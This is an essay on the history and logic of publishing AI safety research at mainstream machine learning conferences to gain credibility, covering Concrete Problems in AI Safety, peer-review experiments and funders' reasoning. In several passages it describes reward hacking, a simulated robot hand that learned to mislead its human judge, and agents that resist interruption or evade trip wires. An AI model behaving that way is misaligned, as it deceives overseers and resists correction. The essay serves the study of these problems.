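# The case for publishing AI safety research at mainstream machine learning venues to win credibility for catastrophic-risk concerns

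## The argument and the situation it answered

Between about 2015 and 2020, many of the funders and researchers who worried about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) wanted safety research published as ordinary papers at mainstream machine learning venues. Catastrophic risk is the risk that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of civilisation, up to human extinction. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. These funders and researchers wanted the technical results, but they also expected the papers to make their concern respectable and so attract recruits, money and political trust. This expectation is the credibility rationale. Credibility here means people's readiness to take a claim or a researcher seriously without checking the work themselves.

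### Warnings from outside the field

In 2015 the best-known warnings about catastrophic risks from AI came from people who did not work in machine learning. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had published the book *Superintelligence* the year before. Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit previously called the Singularity Institute. Much of their thinking went back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to improve themselves, and that repeated improvements would leave human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from such an "intelligence explosion". They worried that a very capable system could do enormous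 damage without any malice if its designers had specified its goal slightly wrong.

Many researchers in the field dismissed this concern. In a well-known remark at a San Francisco conference in March 2016, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese web company Baidu, said that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Fortune, 2016). He did not object to committees on the subject, but he did not want to sit on one. He had explained his reasoning at more length in an earlier interview, Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*. Some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, he said, but that was so far away that he did not know how to work on it productively. A conference paper could do little about the distance in time, but one that posed a workable problem would directly answer the complaint that there was nothing useful to do.

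A similar attitude appeared in the summer of 2016, when the White House co-hosted four workshops on AI. Fortune (2016) listed the topics: legal questions in Seattle, AI for social good in Washington, safety and control in Pittsburgh, and near-term social and economic effects in New York. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, watched all four. Conn (2016) recalled in *Transcript* that researchers kept insisting the talks should deal only with short-term issues. Then they described their own research, much of which concerned control, transparency and bias, which also matter for advanced systems. This is an interested observer's impression, since Conn's employer was a party to the dispute, but the programme supports part of it. "Safety" was already respectable enough to have its own workshop, and Carnegie Mellon University's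 *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists a speaker from the Future of Life Institute at the technical meeting the day before. People did not want to discuss superintelligence. In the White House report that followed in October, a government committee judged that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy, according to MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

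Researchers seem to have been less sceptical in private. In early 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that became a major funder of AI safety work, and his colleagues requested 35 conversations with researchers they did not know well, especially sceptics. They got 25, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky reported fewer strong sceptics than expected. Most of the researchers had not spent significant time on the question. The sample probably underrepresents sceptics, since a few prominent people whom Karnofsky suspected of deep scepticism declined to talk.

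Karnofsky's own history shows how a lack of expert support could put off funders. For years he had doubted MIRI, chiefly because hardly anyone with relevant-seeming expertise endorsed its arguments, as he explained in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). He assumed that the experts had strong counterarguments and were not bothering to state them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on machine learning. He began to suspect that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject, or reluctant to discuss it "for fear of appearing unserious to others", and did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss it. If so, the experts' silence was weak evidence about the risk, yet outsiders with money were treating it as strong evidence, as Karnofsky himself had done. The credibility rationale proposes to end this silence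 by giving researchers a respectable way to take up the subject.

### How machine learning publishes

Machine learning academics communicate and publish their results mainly through conferences rather than journals, as Dewey (2017) explained to an audience of donors and activists in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. In most other sciences, a conference talk is provisional and the journal article is the lasting record. The leading machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018), ICML and ICLR. Authors submit a complete paper by a deadline, and other researchers peer review it, advising the organisers whether to accept it. Accepted papers are published in the proceedings and presented as talks or posters. Universities and companies give considerable weight to publications at these conferences when hiring.

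A new subject can enter a leading conference more easily through a workshop, a side event on a single theme that usually lasts a day. The organisers propose the theme to the conference, invite the speakers, and choose short papers through their own, lighter review. A small group can therefore get a subject onto the programme before any paper on it has passed the main review. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants in this area, thought that supporting workshops was a good way to build a community, and pointed to one called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. In the credibility rationale, the mainstream venues are the leading conferences and their workshops, though acceptance at a workshop is worth less.

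A preprint is a paper that researchers post publicly before peer review, usually on the website arXiv. Colleagues can often read, cite and build on it for months before a conference decides whether to accept it, so specialists don't depend on acceptance to learn about a paper. Acceptance adds a judgment by other researchers, which matters most to people who cannot assess the paper themselves.

Much of the early work on catastrophic risk had no such judgment behind it. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) cites six technical reports on long-term problems that MIRI issued itself, along with several workshop papers. The exceptions include a paper from ICML 2000, a mainstream venue, on inferring what an agent wants from its behavior, which the agenda suggests as a method for giving powerful AI systems the right values. Stuart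 Russell and Andrew Ng had written that paper for other reasons, before Ng compared the subject of catastrophic risk to overpopulation on Mars.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

That agenda came out of the first organised attempt to bring the concern into the field. In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought about 80 people to San Juan for a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the goal was to identify research directions that would help maximise the benefits of AI while avoiding pitfalls. The scientific organisers were mostly insiders: three founders of the AI company DeepMind, the research director of Google, and Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook. The organisers admitted no journalists, and nobody could share another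 participant's remarks without permission. Most of the programme dealt with economics, law and the prospects for human-level AI. In one session, titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", Bostrom gave a talk and Yudkowsky sat on a panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind.

Conn (2015) wrote in the Future of Life Institute's newsletter that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the meeting, and that by the end "essentially everyone had signed" an open letter. The institute published the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), on 11 January. It is short and mild, and the words "superintelligence" and "extinction" do not appear in it. The signatories recommended more research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", which they explained as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They included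 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three leading figures in modern machine learning, as well as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI and a vocal critic of long-term worries, also signed. More than 8,000 people eventually did so.

Etzioni and Yudkowsky could both sign the letter, so it committed its signatories to rather little. Karnofsky did not regard it at the time as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. But he counted the conference as a major reason for changing his mind, because any decisive objection the experts had been holding back should have come out there, and according to the reports he heard, none had.

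The research agenda did the more delicate work. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark divided it into short-term and long-term priorities and sorted the computer science in both halves under the same headings:

- Verification asks whether the engineers built the system right, meaning whether one can prove that it meets its formal requirements.
- Validity asks whether they built the right system. A robot vacuum cleaner with the task of picking up as much dirt as possible can meet that requirement by dumping its dirt and collecting it again, over and over.
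- Security concerns deliberate manipulation by outsiders.
- Control asks whether people can still correct a system after it starts running.

The long-term half of the paper returns to the same questions with much more capable machines. The vacuum cleaner's trick becomes an agent that seizes control of its own reward signal. The control problem becomes that a system choosing the best actions for a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot finish the task once it is off. Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion come last. A reader who accepts that the vacuum cleaner is a real engineering problem thus reaches Bostrom's scenario gradually, without having to accept anything outlandish at any single step. The paper argued that a non-negligible probability of that scenario was enough to justify a modest investment in research, much as people insure a house that will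 probably never burn down. It also denied that the agenda was "anti-AI", which suggests a fear that readers would see it that way. The paper appeared in *AI Magazine*, the magazine of the field's main scientific society.

Immediately afterward, Elon Musk gave $10 million, which paid for a grants competition. The institute also went to the conferences, and Conn's newsletter records a booth at ICML in July 2015 and a symposium on the social effects of machine learning at NIPS that December. Getting the subject into the proceedings, however, would take papers that reviewers were willing to accept. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a widely read attempt to define suitable problems, appeared in June 2016.

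### The five premises

Proponents rarely set out the whole argument in one place. Parts of it appear in grant write-ups, talks and blog posts, and together they make up five premises.

1. Researchers can pose work relevant to catastrophic risk as problems that mainstream venues accept. The difficult word is "relevant", since a problem can become acceptable to reviewers by losing its connection to advanced AI.
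2. Acceptance makes outsiders take the work seriously. The outsiders include funders, officials, students choosing a thesis topic, and machine learning researchers with other specialities.
3. This brings in researchers and money, earns policymakers' trust, and reduces stigma, meaning the professional cost, real or feared, of being seen to take catastrophic AI risk seriously.
4. Respect for the papers carries over to the concern about catastrophe that motivated them. Without this carry-over, a field could admire a paper on robot vacuum cleaners and go on thinking that its author's deeper worry was silly.
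5. All this comes soon enough, and cheaply enough, to beat the alternatives. Researchers could instead work on whatever problem they judged most important and ignore the venues, or write for the public, or advise governments directly. How soon is soon enough depends on timelines, the estimates of how long it will be until AI transforms society.

The full argument needs all five premises to hold, which makes it weaker than it looks. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, all five would hold about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). That estimate is too harsh in one respect, because each premise can be partly true and the benefits can arrive separately. Students might take up safety problems because they find them interesting, whatever they think about extinction. But a policymaker's trust does little for the cause if it covers a researcher's results on image classifiers but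 not the same researcher's warnings about catastrophe.

Karnofsky's conversion, the best-documented case of an influential outsider changing his mind, gives the second premise only mixed support. He had clearly been relying on expert endorsement in place of his own judgment, as outsiders do according to the premise. But he was moved by the reception of a book, a closed-door conference, and conversations with friends in the field, and accepted papers were not among the main reasons he gave. He also concluded that he should rely less on endorsements in future.

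### The direct case and the indirect case

None of the five premises requires the research to make any AI system safer. The direct case, a different argument for the same papers, holds that researchers discover methods, engineers use them, and the chance of a catastrophic accident falls. The indirect case is that the work does good by enlarging the research community and raising its standing, even if the results prove useless. The credibility rationale belongs to the indirect case and is one explanation of how that benefit arises. It serves the broader strategy of field-building, which means spending money and effort to enlarge and improve a research community.

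In a May 2016 post, Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a major priority, arguing that the cause was important, neglected and tractable. It was important because AI might bring a change as large as the industrial revolution, possibly within twenty years, with a risk of catastrophic misuse or accidents. It was neglected because few people were doing dedicated technical work on the risks, and the culture and institutions of machine learning gave researchers little incentive to start. Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, but by 2016 he thought there were technical problems worth working on, and that solving them might directly reduce the risk of accidents from later systems. He added that the work could also help build the community of people who would face those systems, and that supporting a growing field could prove useful even if the specific research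 did not.

Open Philanthropy used the same two-part reasoning in its grant-making. It explained that it valued its 2015 contribution to the grants competition both for the output of the extra projects and for the "less tangible benefits" of supporting the field's first formal call for proposals. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy wrote that the competition had probably improved the "perceived legitimacy" of safety research, among other things, though its staff were unsure by how much. Dewey made the indirect case by asking his audience to compare two worlds. In one, transformative AI arrives somewhat by surprise, and few people have spent their careers thinking about it. In the other, professional researchers have been working for years and criticising each other's results. He thought good outcomes were much more likely in the second.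 He also admitted that field-building had a practical appeal, because nobody can run repeated experiments on the long-term future, but a funder can at least measure whether a field is growing.

The two cases support each other up to a point. Karnofsky expected field-building to go best if the people he funded were doing "good and plausibly useful work", and he warned that pushing lines of research without the support of leading researchers could lead people to take all risk-focused research less seriously. But the direct case is a reason to work on whichever problem matters most for advanced AI, however strange it looks to a reviewer, while the credibility rationale is a reason to choose one that the reviewer will recognise as good machine learning. By 2017 Open Philanthropy's staff had grown more concerned about proposals that addressed safety in name but continued work the applicants would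 have done anyway. A paper from such a project could pass peer review and add to the field's standing without reducing the risk.

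## How a worry about catastrophe became a publishable problem

The first premise requires problems that reviewers will accept and that still bear on advanced AI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) proposed five such problems and became the standard example of how to turn the worry into ordinary research. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah led the work at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. They called their subject "accidents", meaning harmful behavior that a machine learning system's designers had not intended.

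That definition covers both a robot that breaks a vase and a superintelligent machine that kills everyone, but "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" focuses on accidents like the broken vase. It cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the extreme scenarios that had featured in much of the public discussion, and argues that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents" and that doing so can lead to speculation that lacks precision. Its survey of related work puts MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, under the heading "Futurist Community", and notes that MIRI had studied a few of the same issues "at a more philosophical level".

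The distance between "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the futurists was partly a matter of presentation. One of its five problems, reward hacking, generalises what MIRI and others called wireheading. Its section on side effects cites a 2012 piece on "reduced impact" by Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute. Paul Christiano, a co-author, had support from the grants competition that followed the Puerto Rico conference. The acknowledgements thank Karnofsky and Dewey alongside senior Google researchers.

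### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues wrote mostly about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to take the actions that earn the most reward. The reward is a number, and the designer usually writes the formula for it, called the reward function or objective. The authors sorted accidents by the point at which this process goes wrong:

- The designer writes the wrong objective, so that even a system that learned perfectly would do harm.
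- The designer knows the right objective, or can at least judge results, but can't afford to check often. The system then extrapolates badly from a few judgments.
- The objective is right, but the system does damage while it is still learning, or because it learned from poor or unrepresentative data.

An imaginary robot that cleans offices illustrates all five problems, and the authors suggested first experiments for each.

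| Source of failure | Problem | What the cleaning robot does | A first experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean | Have an agent move a block past randomly placed vases without telling it to avoid them |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Disables its vision so that it finds no messes | Let an agent distort its own perception, and see whether it still does the task |
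| Objective too expensive to check | Scalable oversight | Throws out a phone with the candy wrappers, because it can't ask about every object | Show an agent its reward in only 10 per cent of practice runs |
| Faulty learning | Unsafe exploration | Tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet | Build toy worlds with dangers that a clever agent could predict |
| Faulty learning | Distributional shift | Uses harsh factory chemicals in an office | Train a speech recogniser that knows when noise or an accent has made it unreliable |

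The side-effects problem shows how quickly a vague worry becomes a technical problem. The designer of an office robot cannot list everything it should leave alone, so the natural remedy is a general penalty for changing things. The designer measures how far the office is from its initial state and subtracts a multiple of that distance from the reward. But the robot now loses points for every change, whoever causes it, so it has a reason to stop people from moving the chairs. A better version compares the present office with the office as it would be if the robot had stood still. That version fails when the robot is carrying a heavy box, because doing nothing is then dangerous. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests further repairs and points out problems with several of them. A reviewer can follow all this without an opinion on superintelligence, even though a powerful machine that resists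 every change people try to make is plainly a large-scale safety problem.

Not all five problems needed this sort of translation. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged a sizable literature on unsafe exploration and distributional shift, and called exploration arguably the most studied problem on their list. Amodei told Conn in a podcast that August that researchers had written about the problems separately, often for one particular application, and that he had wanted to bring the work together and update it for modern neural networks. There was much less prior work on side effects and reward hacking, the two problems with the closest ties to the futurists. The list combined subjects that machine learning researchers already accepted with others that they mostly did not, and only the unfamiliar ones really test the premise.

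### From seizing the reward to closing the eyes

The idea of reward hacking began as a thought about very capable machines. A computer has to calculate the reward somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and a capable enough system could take over that hardware and award itself the maximum without doing the task. If a person supplies the reward, perhaps by pressing a button, the system has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. If people might shut it down and so end the reward, it has an incentive to stop them. Amodei and colleagues kept most of this argument in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", including the possible harm to people. They listed it last among six causes of reward hacking, under the dry name "environmental embedding", and said it seemed particularly hard to prevent.

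The cleaning robot can cheat without touching any hardware. The designer wants a clean office, but the robot can observe the office only through its camera, so the designer penalizes it for the messes it sees. Suppose there are ten messes, the robot can clean one a minute, and at the end of each minute it loses a point for every mess in view. If it works steadily, it loses nine points, then eight, and so on down to zero, for a total of 45. If it closes its eyes at the start, it loses none. A learning algorithm that compares the two totals will choose to close the robot's eyes, and a better algorithm will find that solution sooner.

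The robot example keeps the gap between the outcome the designer wanted and the signal the system receives, and stronger optimisation still makes that gap worse. But the robot is no cleverer than its owner, has no one to coerce, and doesn't resist correction. If it fails, the office stays dirty, and the owner will notice and fix the problem. Amodei and colleagues also noted that a perfect reward function always exists in theory, since one can write a formula that takes account of everything the robot has done and observed. In practice, such formulas are often too complicated to use.

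To study reward hacking experimentally, Amodei and colleagues proposed more realistic versions of the "delusion box" from earlier theoretical work. The researcher takes a standard simulated environment and adds a device that lets the agent alter what it perceives. In a simple version, a student could draw a grid with dirt on some squares and give the agent one extra action that replaces its view with a picture of a clean floor. The student then trains the agent and plots its reward alongside the amount of dirt actually on the floor. If the reward rises but the amount of dirt doesn't fall, the agent is hacking its reward. The student can then try a remedy and check whether the reward again tracks how clean the floor is. Amodei and colleagues also hoped for more ambitious environments in which the opportunity to cheat would arise naturally, such as a physics simulation where an agent could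 bend the light around itself.

The experiment makes the gap measurable, which a conference paper needs. But the student put the loophole there, so they know where it is, and they can reset the simulation after any mishap. These conditions matter when testing one of the paper's defences, the "trip wire". A designer plants a tempting loophole that nobody needs for the task and halts the agent if it exploits it. The paper warns that a sufficiently capable agent might see through the trip wire, leave it alone, and do less obvious harm elsewhere. An agent on a student's grid will not be able to do that, so a trip wire could work in every early experiment and still fail against the kind of system that prompted the concern.

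Researchers soon had an unplanned example of an imperfect reward. In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon and circled there, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, and it outscored human players without finishing the race. The behavior was harmless, but it made the claim about imperfect rewards hard to dismiss as philosophy.

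### Building support for the paper

The researchers also took care over who backed the problems they chose. Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, Christiano at Berkeley, and John Schulman at OpenAI, then a new nonprofit laboratory. Google and OpenAI both promoted the paper. On Google's research blog, Olah's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and described the five problems as "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) said that many machine learning researchers had wondered how much safety research was possible yet. It added that some of the problems were already being built into OpenAI Gym, its toolkit for testing reinforcement learning programs, so other researchers would soon be able to test programs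 on them.

Amodei and Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, discussed the paper in a filmed conversation among the founders that Anthropic published. Amodei recalled starting it partly to put off another project. He said people usually discussed safety in an "abstruse, abstract way", and he and Olah wanted to connect it to the machine learning of the day. The next speaker, almost certainly Olah, called the paper "almost a kind of political project". Amodei had just said that "Chris knows the story", and no other founder was an author. The speaker said many people did not take safety seriously, so the plan was to collect problems they would accept as reasonable, often ones already in the literature, and to recruit credible authors from several institutions. The speaker had also talked to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing.

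The same speaker thought that the list itself "hasn't held up that well" and that these were not really the right problems, but called the paper "a pretty important moment" in building consensus that "something here" was real and worth taking seriously. Few participants, if any, have stated the credibility rationale more plainly. The speaker was looking back years later and had an obvious interest in the paper's importance, but the criticism of the list makes the account more believable. That criticism may even be too harsh, since safety researchers still use the terms "reward hacking" and "scalable oversight" every day, and the speaker did not say which problems had aged badly.

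The recollection also suggests a possible drawback of seeking agreement. A list that 20 colleagues find reasonable will lean towards problems they already recognise, which may not be the ones that matter most for much more capable systems. It is hard to know whether a different list would have found 20 supporters in 2016.

### The reception in 2016

Amodei, who had moved to OpenAI by the time of the podcast, said the response had been "extremely positive", more so than he expected. To his mild surprise, the press had mostly presented the authors as serious engineers thinking about what could go wrong, and had not run alarmist stories about killer robots. Researchers had told him they wanted to work on the problems, and he had met nobody who thought the work shouldn't be done. His interviewer, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, suggested that indifference might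 be a bigger obstacle than opposition. Baum recalled that in his engineering days, colleagues would listen politely to a point about social impact and then go back to work. Amodei did not mind if much of the field did that, provided enough people worked on safety.

Amodei's best example of a convert was Oren Etzioni, the critic of long-term worries, whom he quoted as saying that these were the right people asking the right questions. In the original MIT Technology Review article, Etzioni added, "As for the right answers—time will tell." He liked the paper because its scenarios were specific enough for real research, while earlier warnings had been too vague for engineers to use. But he thought it unclear whether the experiments would be useful in practice. Etzioni had already signed the 2015 open letter, so his support for a research programme was not new, and it did not extend to the larger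 worry. In November 2016 he was still debating that worry in the same magazine with Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, who had written *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

The people most concerned about catastrophe also approved. MIRI, despite its place among the futurists, called the agenda "very promising". Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called the paper "a milestone" and its problems relevant to both near-term and long-term safety. Karnofsky (2016), in a post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recommended it to anyone who wondered whether the risks were tractable, and as a guide to the research that Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. Krakovna and Karnofsky were not quite outside judges, since both had commented on or discussed the paper before its release, and Karnofsky disclosed that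 four of its authors were friends and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy. Etzioni's more guarded approval is better evidence that presenting the worry as research problems persuaded someone who did not already share it.

Amodei attributed Etzioni's change of tone to the paper's concreteness. Doubters had asked how anyone could work on the risk, and now there was a problem "where you can actually sit down and write a paper on it". But his own reason for being concrete was scientific. He believed in what he called the empirical feedback loop, in which a researcher suspects a fault in a system, tests for it, finds the suspicion partly right and partly wrong, and tries again. Science in general had benefited greatly from this loop, he said, and he was most interested in problems that researchers could already test. He did not rule out Bostrom's scenarios and was glad that someone was thinking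 about them. He thought they would result from problems like side effects and reward hacking in a system more powerful than humans. He described his disagreement with the people who worried about them as "more tactical".

This argument depends on whether small failures resemble large ones closely enough for lessons from the boat game to apply to machines that can outwit their operators. It would hold even if nobody's reputation were at stake. In 2016 the scientific and reputational arguments both supported writing the same paper, so it is hard to tell how much each influenced the authors.

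### What passed peer review

*Concrete Problems* was influential, but it is weak evidence that mainstream venues would accept such work. Amodei and colleagues released it as a preprint, and Google's publication record lists it as one. It was a survey and an agenda, while the leading conferences mainly look for new results. The support of Google, OpenAI and 20 colleagues at Google Brain gave it standing without anonymous peer review. The technical papers around it are better evidence of whether the problems themselves were publishable.

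Two of the best-known examples were not really follow-ups. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley had already written up cooperative inverse reinforcement learning when *Concrete Problems* came out, and Amodei and colleagues cited it as one approach to side effects. It extends the idea, from Russell and Ng's 2000 ICML paper, of inferring what someone wants from how they behave. The Berkeley researchers described a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward but only the person knows what earns it, so the robot has to learn the goal from the person's actions. Their paper, presented at NIPS in December 2016, showed that performing the task as well as possible is not always the best way to teach the robot, and that the person may do better to act in a way that makes the goal clear. It turned the original fear, of a machine that pursues the wrong goal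 with complete confidence, into a question about how two cooperating players should share information. Amodei and colleagues thought the approach might also help keep a robot from blocking its off switch, although practical systems were still a long way off.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* addressed the fear more directly. Laurent Orseau of Google's DeepMind and Armstrong asked what happens when people repeatedly interrupt a robot as it learns. If an interruption reduces the robot's reward, it may learn to avoid interruptions, for instance by keeping away from the operator or disabling the button. They proved that this depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of an action by assuming the agent will choose the best available action afterwards, so in the long run interruptions do not distort its estimates. Sarsa, a similar method, learns from what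 the agent actually does next, including what the operator forces it to do, so interruptions distort its estimates. A small change to Sarsa removes the problem.

MIRI (2016) announced in its June newsletter that this paper would be presented at UAI, the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, and noted that much of the press coverage had been hyperbolic. UAI is respected and peer-reviewed but smaller than NIPS, ICML or ICLR, so this was not quite acceptance at a leading mainstream venue. A machine that learns to resist its off switch was about as close to science fiction as the subject got, but the idea passed review once it was stated as a theorem about familiar algorithms. It also did so before *Concrete Problems* could have made the topic respectable.

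The clearest follow-up came a year later. Amodei had promised papers that would tackle the five problems in real systems, and in June 2017 he, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind released *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which appeared at NIPS that December. They were working on scalable oversight: how to train a system towards a goal that a person can recognise but cannot write down, without asking the person to judge everything. *Concrete Problems* had already suggested training a second model to predict the reward, and had judged that approach "eminently feasible". The method repeats three steps:

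1. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behavior and picks the better one.
2. A reward model, *r*, learns to give higher scores to the kind of behavior that people pick. If the scores in the two clips add up to *R*₁ and *R*₂, the model predicts that the person will choose the first with probability *e*^*R*₁ / (*e*^*R*₁ + *e*^*R*₂). Equal totals give an even chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent.
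3. The agent trains on the scores from the reward model, and its new behavior supplies more clips.

The researchers used about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Across their experiments, people judged less than one per cent of the agent's behavior. The work also produced a more worrying example of reward hacking than the robot with closed eyes. OpenAI reported that a simulated robot hand, which was supposed to grasp a ball, had learned to place itself between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding it. The training had rewarded the agent for misleading the person judging it, which did not require a superintelligent machine.

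This is good evidence for the first premise. A problem from the agenda led to a paper by two of the agenda's authors at a leading conference, and the paper's introduction still connected the work to the original worry by citing Bostrom's book in a sentence about systems whose objectives conflict with human values. But reviewers had other reasons to accept it. Amodei and colleagues had written in 2016 that progress on scalable oversight would probably be useful for reinforcement learning regardless of safety, and any AI company would value a way to teach a machine tasks that nobody can specify. Developers later used the same basic method to train chatbots. A reviewer in 2017 could recommend the paper for what it did with 900 comparisons and ignore the sentence citing Bostrom.

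## What acceptance at a conference tells an outsider

The reviewers who accepted the human-preferences paper in 2017 had read it and knew their reasons, but a donor or an official usually knows only that NIPS published it. According to the second premise, knowing this makes outsiders take the work seriously. That may be true even if acceptance doesn't justify taking the work seriously, since people often defer to credentials they don't understand. But credibility based on a misunderstanding is easily lost, so it matters how much an outsider can reasonably infer from an acceptance.

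### Acceptance as a signal

A credential is a visible fact that signals a quality an outsider can't observe. It is informative only to the extent that strong work earns it more often than weak work. If a conference chose its papers by lottery, acceptances would be just as scarce and authors might value them just as much, but an outsider would learn nothing about a paper's quality from one.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. In its odds form:

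odds that the paper is strong, after acceptance = odds before × P(accepted | strong) / P(accepted | weak)

P(accepted | strong) is the probability that reviewers accept a strong paper. The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. In the lottery it is 1, so acceptance doesn't change the odds that a paper is strong.

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers, of which 250 are strong, and reviewers accept 60 per cent of the strong papers and 10 per cent of the weak ones. They accept 150 strong papers and 75 weak ones, or 22.5 per cent of the total. Because strong papers are six times as likely to be accepted as weak ones, acceptance raises the probability that a paper is strong from 25 per cent to about 67 per cent. Rejection lowers it to about 13 per cent.

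If a second, equally good committee reviewed the 225 accepted papers without knowing the earlier decisions, it would accept 60 per cent of the 150 strong papers and 10 per cent of the 75 weak ones, or 97 or 98 in total. It would reject about 57 per cent of the 225. So two committees can disagree about most of the papers one of them accepted, even though both strongly favour good work. Acceptance still has value when the reversal rate is high, but any single acceptance is partly luck.

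Authors can also resubmit a rejected paper. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR have separate deadlines each year, and an outsider who sees a paper at one rarely knows whether another rejected it. If authors submit a paper unchanged up to three times, a strong one gets in somewhere with probability 1 − 0.4³, or 94 per cent, and a weak one with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent. The likelihood ratio drops from 6 to about 3.5, and the share of published papers that are strong drops from 67 to 54 per cent. These estimates are somewhat too pessimistic, because many authors improve a paper after a rejection.

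### Reviewing the same papers twice

NeurIPS has twice measured how often a second committee would disagree. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisited the first experiment, which they had run as programme chairs in 2014. They chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and divided the reviewers into two groups, so that each paper went through the whole process twice. Four papers dropped out. Both committees accepted 22 of the remaining 166 and rejected 101, and they disagreed about 43, or 25.9 per cent. (The text of the report gives 25.0 per cent, but that is a slip. Lawrence's slides, *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* (2015), have the correct figure.)

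The 2021 programme chairs repeated the experiment at a conference more than five times as large. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe how they duplicated a random tenth of the submissions, recruited twice the usual number of reviewers for each, and split them at random between the two copies. The reviewers did not know about the duplicates. When the first reviews went out to authors, 882 of these papers were still under consideration, and the committees disagreed about 203 of them, or 23.0 per cent. Excluding the 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, which were counted as agreements, raises the rate to 26.6 per cent.

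| | Worked example | NIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | – | 166 | 882 |
| Average share a committee accepted | 22.5% | 26.2% | 22.7% |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.5% | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 56.7% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 16.5% | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The real committees were a little more consistent than committees that accepted papers at random would have been. In 2021, random committees would have disagreed about 35.1 per cent of papers, and about 77 per cent of their acceptances would not have survived a second review. The 2014 figures are much less certain because each committee accepted only about 40 of the duplicated papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that the true share of acceptances that would survive could be anywhere from under 40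 to over 60 per cent. John Langford, a machine learning researcher writing for Communications of the ACM, called the chance that a second review would reverse an acceptance "arbitrariness" and estimated it at about 60 per cent for 2014.

In 2021 the chairs showed the senior reviewers the other committee's discussion and asked why the two committees had disagreed. In 48 per cent of the answers, the reviewers described the paper as borderline. In other cases one committee had found a wrong proof or closely related earlier work that the other missed. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

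The conference's highest honours are no safer a guide than acceptance. NeurIPS picks a small fraction of accepted papers for talks or "spotlights". In the 2021 experiment, one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers and the other picked 25, with only three in common. That overlap is barely better than chance, so an outsider should not be much more impressed by a safety paper that earned a talk than by one that earned a poster.

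All these figures measure consistency, and consistent reviewers can still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers by how many references they contain, which would agree perfectly without selecting for quality. So the close match between the worked example and the experiments does not establish that two thirds of NeurIPS papers are strong. Other assumptions, such as that reviewers share a taste for fashionable topics, would fit the same numbers.

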